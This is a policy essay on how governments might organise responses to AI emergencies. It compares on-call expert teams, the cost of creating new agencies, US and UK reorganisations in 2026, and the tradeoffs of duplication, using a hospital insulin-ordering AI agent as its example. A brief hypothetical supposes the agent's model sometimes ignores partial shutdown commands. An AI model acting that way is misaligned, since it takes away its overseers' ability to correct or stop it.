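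Slow hiring is an obstacle as well as pay. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told the November conference that roughly 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through her organisation. She asked whether agencies could hire an interested candidate within two months, since many people accept another job while they wait. A new agency would not solve this problem if it used the same hiring process.

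Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Past drug use may disqualify others or put them off applying.

Some AI emergencies do not involve secret information, however. The logs of a hospital ordering agent belong to a company, and the expert reading them may need a confidentiality agreement instead of a security clearance. A government could recruit some reservists for accidents in ordinary industries and require clearances only for those working on foreign attacks or weapons. The first group could include foreign researchers and would be much quicker to set up.

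Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because the people who best understand an AI system often work for the company that built it. Many own or expect to receive shares in the company. An engineer from the supplier of the insulin agent might believe that blocking only the insulin orders is safe, but would also know that their employer could lose its biggest customers in a complete shutdown. An engineer from a competitor might be biased towards a complete shutdown.

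Federal rules normally restrict officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Company experts would be reluctant to sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, and in a crisis they may not have time to. Lighter rules apply to "special government employees", who serve for limited periods each year, and different rules apply to contractors. These arrangements make it easier to hire company experts, but the experts still have reasons to favour their employers.

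The government can reduce the danger by getting technical explanations and advice from different people. The supplier's engineers would explain how the agent works and hand over its logs. Experts from universities, national laboratories or independent research organisations would then advise the official who decides whether to shut the agent down. This would be slower than asking the supplier what to do, but the official would not have to rely on a company's judgement of its own product.

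### An on-call team like the one for nuclear emergencies

For about 50 years, the United States has responded to nuclear emergencies using specialists who have other full-time jobs. It created what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) after an extortionist claimed in 1974 to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The threat was a hoax, but it showed that the FBI had no technical team ready to search a city for a weapon.

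The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) belongs to the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and draws on scientists and engineers at the national laboratories. They normally work on weapons, radiation and related research, but they train for emergencies and take turns on call. If terrorists threatened to use a nuclear device in the United States, the FBI would lead the investigation, and NEST would help find the device and advise on making it safe. The FBI can therefore use the scientists' expertise without employing its own nuclear physicists or requiring the scientists to take command.

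Experts can give some help remotely. A police officer who detects unexpected radiation can have the readings sent to an on-call scientist, who can tell a dangerous source from a harmless one, such as a patient who recently had medical treatment. The nearest AI equivalent would be a specialist who examines an agent's logs from home and tells the health department whether an attacker seems to be involved.

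An on-call AI team could combine people from CAISI, the NSA and the national laboratories without moving them to a new agency. If 40 specialists joined and eight were on call at any time, each would be on call one week in five. They would spend the rest of their time on their normal work, so their skills would stay current even if no serious emergency happened for years. In an emergency, the eight would start the response while their colleagues came in to cover later shifts.

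The comparison has limits. AI changes much faster than the physics of a nuclear weapon, which the government's own laboratories have studied for decades. Brookie and colleagues report that companies released 18 advanced models in the eight months an Atlantic Council commission spent writing its recommendations. NEST can also bring its own instruments to a search, whereas an AI team may be unable to see anything until a private company gives it access. The team would need regular contact with the companies, and agreements on access to logs, before its first emergency.

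Somebody would also have to run the rota, organise exercises and keep the phone numbers up to date. A small office could do this inside CAISI, which knows the models, or inside the Energy Department, which already runs NEST. Most specialists would stay where they are in either case, but their agencies would have to agree in advance to release them in an emergency.

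## How long does it take to set up a new body, and what does it cost?

Even a small office that runs an on-call team needs time to draw up a rota and agree terms with other agencies. A standalone agency needs much longer, although its official opening date may make the setup look quicker than it was.

A British prime minister can create a department almost in a day with just a short order transferring functions between ministers, according to Government News' *UK report warns against rushed restructures*. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned in 2019 that a department announced on a Friday can exist by Monday but will not run at full capacity "for months, if not years", The Independent reported.

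A new AI emergency agency could have a director, an office and a website by the Friday evening of the insulin shortage, but still have no engineer on duty and no agreement with the AI agent's supplier on access to the agent's logs.

### Four new bodies and their first tests

Four bodies created since 2002, two in the United States and two in Britain, are useful comparisons. Three dealt with emergencies, and the fourth became Britain's AISI.

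| Body | First proposed | Legal basis | Opened | First major test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | June 2002 | Act of Congress, November 2002 | January 2003, with most agencies joining in March | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 |
| UK Health Security Agency | August 2020 | Ministers' decision | April 2021, with full duties from October | Omicron variant of COVID-19, November 2021 |
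| US Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | January 2022 | Act of Congress, December 2022 | Summer 2023 | Bird flu in dairy cattle, March 2024 |
| UK AI taskforce, now AISI | April 2023 | Ministers' decision | June 2023 as a taskforce, November 2023 as an institute | No large AI emergency so far |

The time from proposal to full opening ranged from about six months for AISI to about 18 months for the pandemic office, which spent most of that time waiting for Congress. The last column involves some judgement. For example, Homeland Security dealt with a huge power cut in 2003 and four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, but Katrina was its first catastrophe.

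Two of the four bodies were mergers, which makes their setup look faster than it was. The UK Health Security Agency took over laboratories, contact tracers and disease specialists that were already working on COVID-19. They kept working while managers set up the new agency, so Britain could already test for Omicron when it arrived eight weeks after the full opening. The management took longer to settle, and the government's auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion on the agency's first annual accounts.

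AISI began with far less. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce that became AISI, said that the department had only one full-time researcher on advanced AI when he arrived in June 2023. The taskforce had £100 million and strong support from the prime minister, and it demonstrated tests of AI models at an international summit that November. But testing can be done during working hours, so AISI did not need night staff or any agreement with hospitals about who would switch off an agent.

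Congress could create an AI emergency agency by merging the Commerce Department's AI testing centre with parts of CISA and the NSA. The agency would start with experienced people, but the merger would disrupt the work they already do. Starting from nothing would disrupt very little, but the agency might have hardly anyone to send to an emergency in its first year.

### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

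The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The GAO, Congress's auditor, added the merger to its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had joined the department. It warned that large organisations typically need five to seven years to complete such a change.

If anything, that estimate was optimistic. In August 2007 the GAO reported that the department had met 78 of 171 performance expectations, including only 5 of 24 in emergency preparedness and response. The GAO gradually narrowed its warning as the department improved, but in 2025, 22 years after the merger, it still listed the department's information technology and financial management as high-risk.

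FEMA, one of the 22 agencies, had been independent since 1979, and in the late 1990s its director sat in the president's Cabinet. In the new department, the director reported to a secretary whose main concern was terrorism, and FEMA lost control of some of the grants that help states prepare for disasters. In July 2005 the secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that he would move FEMA's remaining preparedness work to another part of the department, which would separate the staff who planned with state officials from those who responded after a storm.

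Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, before that last change took effect. The federal response was slow and confused, and part of the confusion came from the new structure. Officials were using a national response plan that was less than a year old. Chertoff did not declare the storm an "incident of national significance" until the day after it struck, and House investigators later thought he should have done so about two days before it arrived. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, admitted bypassing Chertoff and calling the White House directly.

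Brown blamed the merger for weakening his agency. He had reason to blame it, since he had resigned two weeks after the storm amid criticism of his performance and lack of experience. But former FEMA officials had given similar warnings before Katrina, before there was a failed response to excuse.

There is good evidence that the merger does not deserve most of the blame. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, before the merger, and it recovered over the following years under a better director while still independent. New Orleans flooded because its levees failed, and state and city officials were late to evacuate people who had no cars. Senate investigators concluded that FEMA had never been ready for a catastrophe on this scale.

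The Coast Guard joined the same department in the same month as FEMA, and it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Congress had transferred it whole and written protections for its existing missions into the law, while FEMA had fewer protections and lost some of its work. But the Coast Guard was also much larger and had its own boats and helicopters, so the comparison cannot prove that the way it was transferred explains its better performance.

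The reorganisation probably weakened FEMA, which was already weak. Congress responded in 2006 by returning most of FEMA's preparedness work and limiting the Homeland Security secretary's power to take functions away from it, though it kept FEMA inside the department. For AI, this suggests that a government moving a testing team into a new agency should move the whole team and keep the people who write the emergency plans together with those who will carry them out.

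### The price of a new department

Governments rarely record what reorganisations cost, so most British figures come from the Institute for Government. Its 2010 report *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* put the first-year cost of a wholly new department at £15 million or more, just for the extra staff and buildings needed to support a new team of ministers. The energy and climate department, created in 2008, cost about that much. The environment department cost more than £30 million and the Department for Work and Pensions almost £175 million, according to Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs*. Work and Pensions cost the most because it was large and had to bring the pay of its merged workforces into line.

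Staff also get less done while they adjust. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) estimated a further cost of up to £34 million, which includes this lost work. According to Jim Dunton, the estimate assumes that a fifth of staff become 20 per cent less productive for ten months. The institute's own summary adds the £34 million to the £15 million setup cost, but Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, treats it as the total, with £19 million of it for lost productivity.

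Neither figure is precise. *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, from the TaxPayers' Alliance, a campaign group that favours lower public spending, points out that the £15 million in the 2019 report seems to come from the institute's 2010 model. Prices have risen a good deal since then, but an AI emergency body would be much smaller than a government department and might not have its own minister.

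These sums are small for a government but large for the offices that currently work on AI. £15 million, or about $20 million, is twice what the US testing centre receives in a year. The Institute for Government (2019) noted that the British Treasury refuses to provide extra money for reorganisations, so officials spend time looking for it instead of doing the new organisation's work.

The productivity estimate may also understate the danger to a small team of specialists. For a team of 40 AI experts, it would mean eight people each losing a day a week for ten months. The team could cope with that, but perhaps not with losing the two people who best understand a particular company's models. Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science in the prime minister's office, told MPs in September 2026 that unexplained moves make technical staff look for other jobs, and that the best find them quickly,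 according to CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026). AI specialists can find new jobs more easily than most.

### Why a law did not protect the pandemic office

The White House has set up and lost pandemic units more than once. After the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration created a global health security team in the National Security Council. The first Trump administration merged it into other teams in 2018, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Congress then tried to make the arrangement last by passing a law that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy.

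The White House office opened seven months after Biden signed the law, led by Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general. When bird flu spread through American dairy herds in 2024, the office coordinated the Agriculture Department, which dealt with the cattle, and the health agencies, which dealt with infected farm workers. So the office had some experience with a real outbreak before it lost its staff.

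Friedrichs left when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and news reports that year described the office as effectively unstaffed. Gerald Parker, who ran biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025. The law still required the office to exist, but it could not make the president appoint people or listen to them. Akash Wasil, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, proposed copying this office for AI, partly because its director would advise the president directly, but that benefit depends on the post being filled.

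AISI, by contrast, has no law of its own, so a prime minister could close it quickly, yet it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In these two cases, continued political support mattered more than a law. An AI emergency office could still benefit from some legal protection, because it might go years without a serious emergency and seem like an easy way to save money.

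*The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) contrasts Britain with continental European countries, where administrative law governs changes to government bodies and they can take years. Kattel thinks Britain's flexibility can produce new kinds of institution as well as pointless change. The flexibility that lets a government create an AI agency in a week also lets it abolish the agency just as quickly.

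### Britain abolishes its technology department

On 20 July 2026, his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was about three and a half years old and was responsible for AI policy and AISI. Jones (2026) reported the decision that evening in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed it two days later.

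By coincidence, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on the same day that the responsible British department closed. Any official who wanted to know what OpenAI's finding meant for Britain would have been asking during the closure.

Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments:

| New home | What it received |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AISI, overall AI strategy and the use of AI in public services |
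| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, AI growth and infrastructure policy, and the unit that invests in British AI companies |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | The Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety and the cyber security bill |

The government argued that technology policy should not have its own department because technology matters to every part of the economy. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reports that Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale and constant restructuring among DSIT's problems. Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake because the department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation. She argued that if DSIT was too weak,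 Burnham could have given it more support.

The transfers were still unfinished weeks after the announcement. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that on 6 August the MP who chairs the science and technology committee was still asking ministers to confirm which teams would go where. More than seven weeks after the abolition, the government had not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). Some of the staff had barely finished the previous reorganisation. Computer Weekly quoted Gilbert as saying that they had moved to new laptops that week.

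The evidence that the change damaged AISI is weaker. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported that industry groups had warned it would slow the institute's work, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI and waited almost two months for confirmation. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director about the delay but did not blame the reorganisation. AISI's testing of the most advanced models was also interrupted, but that was because the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the testing had resumed by 12 October.

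The new arrangement may even help in an emergency. AISI now belongs to the department that plans for national crises, so officials handling an insulin shortage can more easily find someone who can read an AI agent's logs. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce close to his office. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott would lead it. In September, AISI's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

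Some of that advantage disappears if nobody is sure who decides. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, and a third department is responsible for the cyber security bill. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reported that the previous move of the Government Digital Service, in 2024, caused operational delays that a parliamentary committee was still criticising two years later. A few quiet months at AISI are therefore not enough to judge the latest change.

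### How far AI might advance in 18 months

The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. He called this "an eternity in AI", equivalent to three generations of the most advanced models.

Researchers often measure AI agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an agent completes successfully half the time. Suppose that this horizon doubles every four months and that a new agency needs 18 months to become operational, as long as the American pandemic office took to get from a draft bill to its opening. In those 18 months the horizon would double 4.5 times, making it about 23 times as long.

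If agents could handle two-hour tasks when the government announced the agency, they could handle tasks of about 45 hours, more than a normal working week, by the time the agency was ready. An agent that once needed a person to check its work every couple of hours might then run a hospital's ordering system for days without supervision, so more damage could build up before anyone checked.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain. METR found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while estimates based only on recent models are closer to three or four months. Over 18 months, horizons would grow by a factor of about 6 if they doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 64 if they doubled every three. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could also slow progress. Measurement is becoming less reliable because METR has too few long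 tasks to test the best agents properly.

A horizon 23 times as long also does not mean 23 times as much danger. The tests mostly involve software tasks, and an agent that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for a hospital to leave unsupervised. Some of what the agency prepared would stay useful as agents improve, such as a list of hospital telephone numbers, but officials may learn little about next year's models from a test designed for this year's.

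Existing agencies face the same technical change, so the calculation applies to them too. But an agency already at work can learn from each new model as it appears, while a new one may spend its first months advertising jobs and obtaining security clearances.

### Start now, or use what exists?

A long setup time can be a reason to start immediately. If a new body takes 18 months to set up and AI emergencies are becoming more likely, a government that waits for the first disaster will then have to manage without one for a year and a half. The United States created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, and Britain announced its Health Security Agency during the COVID-19 pandemic, so both had to reorganise while the people involved were unusually busy.

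The same delay can be a reason to rely on existing agencies. If the emergency comes next spring, a body that opens the following year will not help, and it may already have taken experts from the agencies that have to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious AI emergency is one in five each year. The chance of at least one within 18 months is then about 28 per cent. A government that had put all its effort into the new body would be poorly prepared for an emergency in that period.

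These two arguments apply to different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. For the first 18 months, the country depends on existing agencies whatever the government decides. Setting up phone numbers, naming lead agencies and running a few rehearsals would take weeks, and a new body could take over these arrangements when it opened. A temporary group can also start much faster than an agency, as President Trump's Super Intelligence Force did. Whether a permanent body is worth building depends more on what existing agencies still could not do after these improvements.

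Britain is now both using existing organisations and creating a new one. In October 2026 the government said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would work out together how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The Budget later that month gave AISI an extra £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit is close to a dedicated body for one kind of AI emergency. Until it has staff on duty, the three existing organisations will have to respond to incidents, and AISI will need to make sure that the unit does not simply recruit AISI's best people.

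## Would a new body reduce turf conflict and duplication?

A new unit starts a turf conflict when it recruits another organisation's best people, even if no one intends it to. The two may then disagree about which of them a company should call, whose tests count and who briefs ministers. A dedicated body for AI emergencies could end such disputes or become another party to them.

### Why agencies defend their territory

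The most familiar reason agencies fight over turf is money. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agency heads try to enlarge their budgets because pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with the budget. If Congress votes a large sum after the first serious AI emergency, much of it will probably go to whichever agency was already in charge.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that independence often mattered more. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described agency heads who wanted tasks that no rival shared, because sharing a task means negotiating with people who have other priorities. Some refused new work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug investigations for decades, partly because he feared that bribes would corrupt his agents.

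Fear of blame can make an agency claim a task or avoid it. Officials want control of work if the public will blame them when somebody else does it badly, but they avoid work that is likely to fail in public. Turf conflict can therefore leave gaps as well as overlaps. In the insulin shortage, several agencies might offer to examine the AI agent, which is interesting and carries little risk. Fewer would want to order hospitals to go back to using the telephone, because whoever gave that order would have to answer for any patient it harmed.

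### When a new body settles who leads

Supporters of a dedicated body expect it to end turf disputes because companies and officials would know whom to call. Sceptics expect the older agencies to carry on as before and the new body to compete with them for authority, and American history has examples of both outcomes.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it most of the powers to protect borrowers that seven agencies had shared. Congress also let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of requesting money each year. Large banks then had one main regulator for consumer lending. The bureau's work still overlapped somewhat with the Federal Trade Commission's, and the two signed an agreement in 2012 on how to share it.

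The Department of Homeland Security had less success with intelligence. In November 2002 Congress told the new department to combine information about terrorist threats to the United States. Two months later President Bush announced a separate centre for much the same purpose, under the head of the CIA. The department had a legal right to see other agencies' reports, but it could not tell the CIA or FBI what to collect or analyse, and those agencies kept most of the experienced staff.

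These cases differ mainly in the powers Congress gave each body. An AI emergency agency would likewise need its own budget, so that it did not have to ask a rival agency to pay for its night staff. It would need authority to assign tasks to other agencies, such as telling CISA to send a team to a hospital supplier that night. It would also need a legal mandate that makes it the only lead agency. A law that only added it to a list of responsible bodies would make it even less clear whom to call first.

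### The order and memorandum of June 2026

In early May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had the best claim to be the government's expert on advanced AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made it the industry's main government contact for testing, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations. On 5 May, it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Specialists from other agencies could join its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

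Within a week, the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to a Reuters check cited in Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said CAISI's staff were told to remove it and given no explanation. By then, officials were arguing over whether testing belonged in a civilian department or with the national security agencies.

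Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was responding too slowly to Anthropic's Mythos model. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, called the dispute a "turf clash". President Trump dropped a planned executive order in May after a last-minute call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. Trump signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

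The table shows how the White House divided the work in two documents issued the same month, the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and the memorandum NSPM-11.

| Body | Tasks in the executive order | Tasks in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software weaknesses; help design the tests and the voluntary scheme for companies | Help with a joint strategy on AI risk |
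| NSA | Help design the tests and the scheme; decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Help AI companies protect their models; propose standard testing methods; help lead the joint strategy |
| CISA | Issue binding cyber defence instructions to civilian agencies; help design the tests and the scheme | None directly, though its parent department helps with the strategy |
| Commerce Department | Give advice on the tests and the scheme, through NIST | None |

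The scheme's 30 days of early access apply only to "covered frontier models", which are those whose hacking abilities cross a classified threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA. The scheme names no one at the Commerce Department to be consulted, although the department's centre had tested more models than any other civilian office.

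The order gives the four bodies many joint tasks, but it provides no new money and gives none of them authority over the others. For testing, only the final decision has a single owner. This arrangement may work for a process with a 60-day deadline, but it would be a poor way to manage an emergency.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" broadly, to include technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but the memorandum's public text never uses the phrase again and assigns the job to no one. A classified annex may assign it. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 senior officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary or the health secretary, so neither is likely to have received instructions about a failing AI agent in a hospital.

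### Should an intelligence agency test AI models?

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. It employs many cyber specialists and knows a lot about what foreign attackers can already do, so it can tell whether a model would let them do more. Secrecy also has advantages, because attackers who read in a public report that a certain model can break into substation controllers would know which model to use.

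Officials who preferred CAISI told CNN that no other agency had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. CNN also reported that much of the industry saw CAISI as its natural contact.

OpenAI publicly argued for the civilian side in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which called for making CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of advanced AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, worried that companies would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this choice, since CAISI cannot delay a product, while a security agency might persuade the White House to try.

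But secrecy is still a problem even if OpenAI's motives are selfish. Suppose the NSA had tested the model inside the insulin-ordering agent and found that it sometimes ignored partial shutdown commands. The health official who must choose at midnight between a partial and a full shutdown may not be cleared to read that finding. The NSA would first have to write an unclassified summary, and few people would be working at that hour to approve it.

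The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that research centres such as those run by MITRE, which work under government contract and take no money from AI developers, assess the models first. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would add another participant and some delay to a crowded process, but the new participant would check the others' work.

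The White House dealt with the dispute by restricting one side. In June it told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the centre had not resumed by November. According to CNN, CAISI also had to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Republican Senator Ted Budd questioned the publishing halt in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Keeping a testing team out of meetings is unlikely to reduce duplication, because colleagues in other agencies can't find out what it has already tested.

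A new AI agency would face the same disagreement. Someone would still have to decide whether its staff needed clearances, whether it published its findings, and whether it answered to the intelligence agencies or a civilian secretary. Unless Congress moved both existing testing teams into the agency, or gave the job to one and stopped the other, the government would have three competing teams instead of two.

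### What has changed since June

Within weeks, the Commerce Department again had a central role, this time using its power over exports to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the directive forced Anthropic to suspend access, and that Mythos returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress". The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model.

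A department with only an advisory role in the June order took the strongest action of the summer because it held a legal power that the others lacked. But its experts had little to do with the decision. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days beforehand, yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Giving an agency the legal power to issue an order therefore doesn't ensure that the president will take its advice.

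The voluntary testing scheme has been slower to appear. Officials finished it in August, but the White House still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to "all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the scheme was fully running or whether any company had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had by then told developers that the scheme would exclude models that anyone can download, which are the hardest to stop in an emergency because no company can switch off every copy.

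The specialists seem to work together better than their superiors do. Horizon noted in June that the NSA's AI centre was working with CAISI on evaluations, and in October the two joined CISA in writing the practices for control incidents. The practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance, which probably made agreement easier, but they still do not specify which agency would lead a response.

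According to the Associated Press, by November CAISSI's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, and the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. Cairncross had lost his job by the end of that month. The disagreement over how closely to scrutinise AI companies outlasted these changes. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* had reported in September that Bessent, Cairncross and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, often pressed for more scrutiny, while Sacks and several technology executives urged the President to hold back. The executives had already stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. Curi (2026) points out in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Super Intelligence Force has to reconcile the same factions.

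Much of what journalists called a turf war was therefore a policy disagreement over how far, if at all, the government should interfere with AI companies. Creating a new agency cannot settle that disagreement. The agency's supporters and opponents would instead fight over its director, its budget and its first decision.

### When duplication is worth paying for

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication could also be a safeguard. Reformers of his time wanted each task to belong to exactly one agency. Landau pointed out that when failure would be dangerous, engineers put spare brakes and circuits into a machine so that it keeps working when a part breaks. Without overlap, a government fails at a task whenever the responsible agency fails. Overlap only helps, though, if the second agency does not fail for the same reason as the first.

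Suppose two agencies watch for AI emergencies, and each misses 20 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent of emergencies (0.2 × 0.2). Paying for a second team would therefore cut the number of missed emergencies to a fifth of what one agency would miss alone.

Duplication also produces more false alarms. Suppose two agencies each independently raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of days without an emergency. The chance that neither does so on a given day is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, so at least one does on 9.75 per cent of those days. Over a year with no emergencies, that means about 36 days with a false alarm, compared with about 18 for a single agency. Hospital managers who have suspended their ordering agent several times because of false alarms may ignore the next warning.

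Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose each agency misses 200 out of 1,000 emergencies, and half of those misses have a common cause, such as a company that tells neither agency what its AI agent has done. Both agencies then miss the same 100 emergencies. Each misses another 100 of the remaining 900, and about 11 of these overlap by coincidence. Both agencies therefore miss about 111 emergencies, or 11 per cent.

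| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Quiet days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent agencies, either can raise the alarm | 4% | 9.75% |
| The same, but half of each agency's misses share a cause | About 11% | 9.75% |
| Two independent agencies, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

(The third row assumes that the agencies' false alarms are still independent.)

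Jonathan Bendor, in *Parallel Systems* (1985), defended Landau against the complaint that public agencies are never truly independent. He showed that a second agency improves reliability as long as the two don't always fail together, and a failure rate of 11 per cent is much better than one of 20. Rivalry can also help. In the American cities where Bendor studied public transport, competing agencies had good reason to look for errors in each other's plans. NSA and CAISI testers might also look for each other's errors if they could see each other's results.

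Even so, a shared cause of misses changes what the government should spend money on. Reducing one agency's misses from 20 to 10 per cent would work slightly better than adding a second agency whose misses are half shared, and would produce half as many false alarms. If most misses happen because companies don't report incidents, a duty to report could be a better investment than another team that relies on the same reports.

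The last row of the table comes from a distinction Larry Heimann made in his work on NASA and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation can act when it should not, or fail to act when it should, and extra units protect against one mistake or the other depending on how they are connected. If any one of several offices can stop a launch, unsafe launches become rarer and needless delays more common. Two AI agencies that must agree before warning anyone will rarely issue false alarms, but they will miss more than a third of emergencies, which is worse than having one agency.

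Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, is more doubtful about redundancy. In a 2004 article, he asked whether posting more guards at nuclear plants would make them safer and gave several reasons why it might not. Any extra guard could be working for a thief. Each guard may also pay less attention, assuming the others are watching. Managers who trust their backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Challenger's booster joints had a second rubber seal behind the first, which gave some managers confidence, but the cold on launch morning stiffened both seals.

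All of Sagan's objections could apply to AI agencies. If each agency holds copies of unreleased models for testing, thieves have more places to steal them from. If a company sends the same report to CAISSI and the NSA, the duty officer at each may assume the other has warned the hospitals. An AI company may release a risky agent sooner because two government teams have looked at it, even though both ran similar tests.

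A government can reduce these problems by having its detectors rely on different information. In the insulin case, one channel could collect reports from pharmacists while another checked the supplier's logs for unusual patterns. If the company missed the fault in its logs, pharmacists would still notice that their insulin had not arrived, whereas two federal offices reading the same company report could both miss it.

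### Why overlap helps detection but harms command

If officials receive two alarms, they can investigate both and lose only some time if one is wrong. Conflicting orders are harder to handle. If the health department tells the supplier to block only insulin orders and CISA tells it to shut down the whole agent, the supplier cannot do both, and its lawyers may spend the next hour working out which agency it has to obey.

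Requiring the two agencies to agree first would avoid contradictory orders but give each of them a veto. It could also cause delay. If the official in charge at each agency has a 90 per cent chance of being ready to decide within an hour, and these chances are independent, both will be ready only 81 per cent of the time, and they may then disagree. An official who fears blame can also wait for the other to go first.

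Command still needs a backup, but the backup should take over only when the leader cannot act, so that only one person gives orders at a time. The health department could have a deputy who decides if nobody can reach the first official within 15 minutes, and CISA could take the lead if the evidence showed that an attacker controlled the agent. This suggests having several bodies that can raise an alarm and one lead for each kind of emergency, with a clear rule for handing over command. A new agency with its own sources would be useful for detection even if it overlapped with others, but giving it command would make matters worse unless the other bodies gave up that role.

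### Agreements instead of mergers

Governments can deal with overlap without creating or merging agencies. The American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi surveyed ways to do this in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). Congress can require one agency to consult another before it acts. Agencies can sign agreements on who does what, or write joint rules and procedures. Freeman and Rossi think these methods often work better than a merger, partly because they keep some of the benefits of having more than one expert agency.

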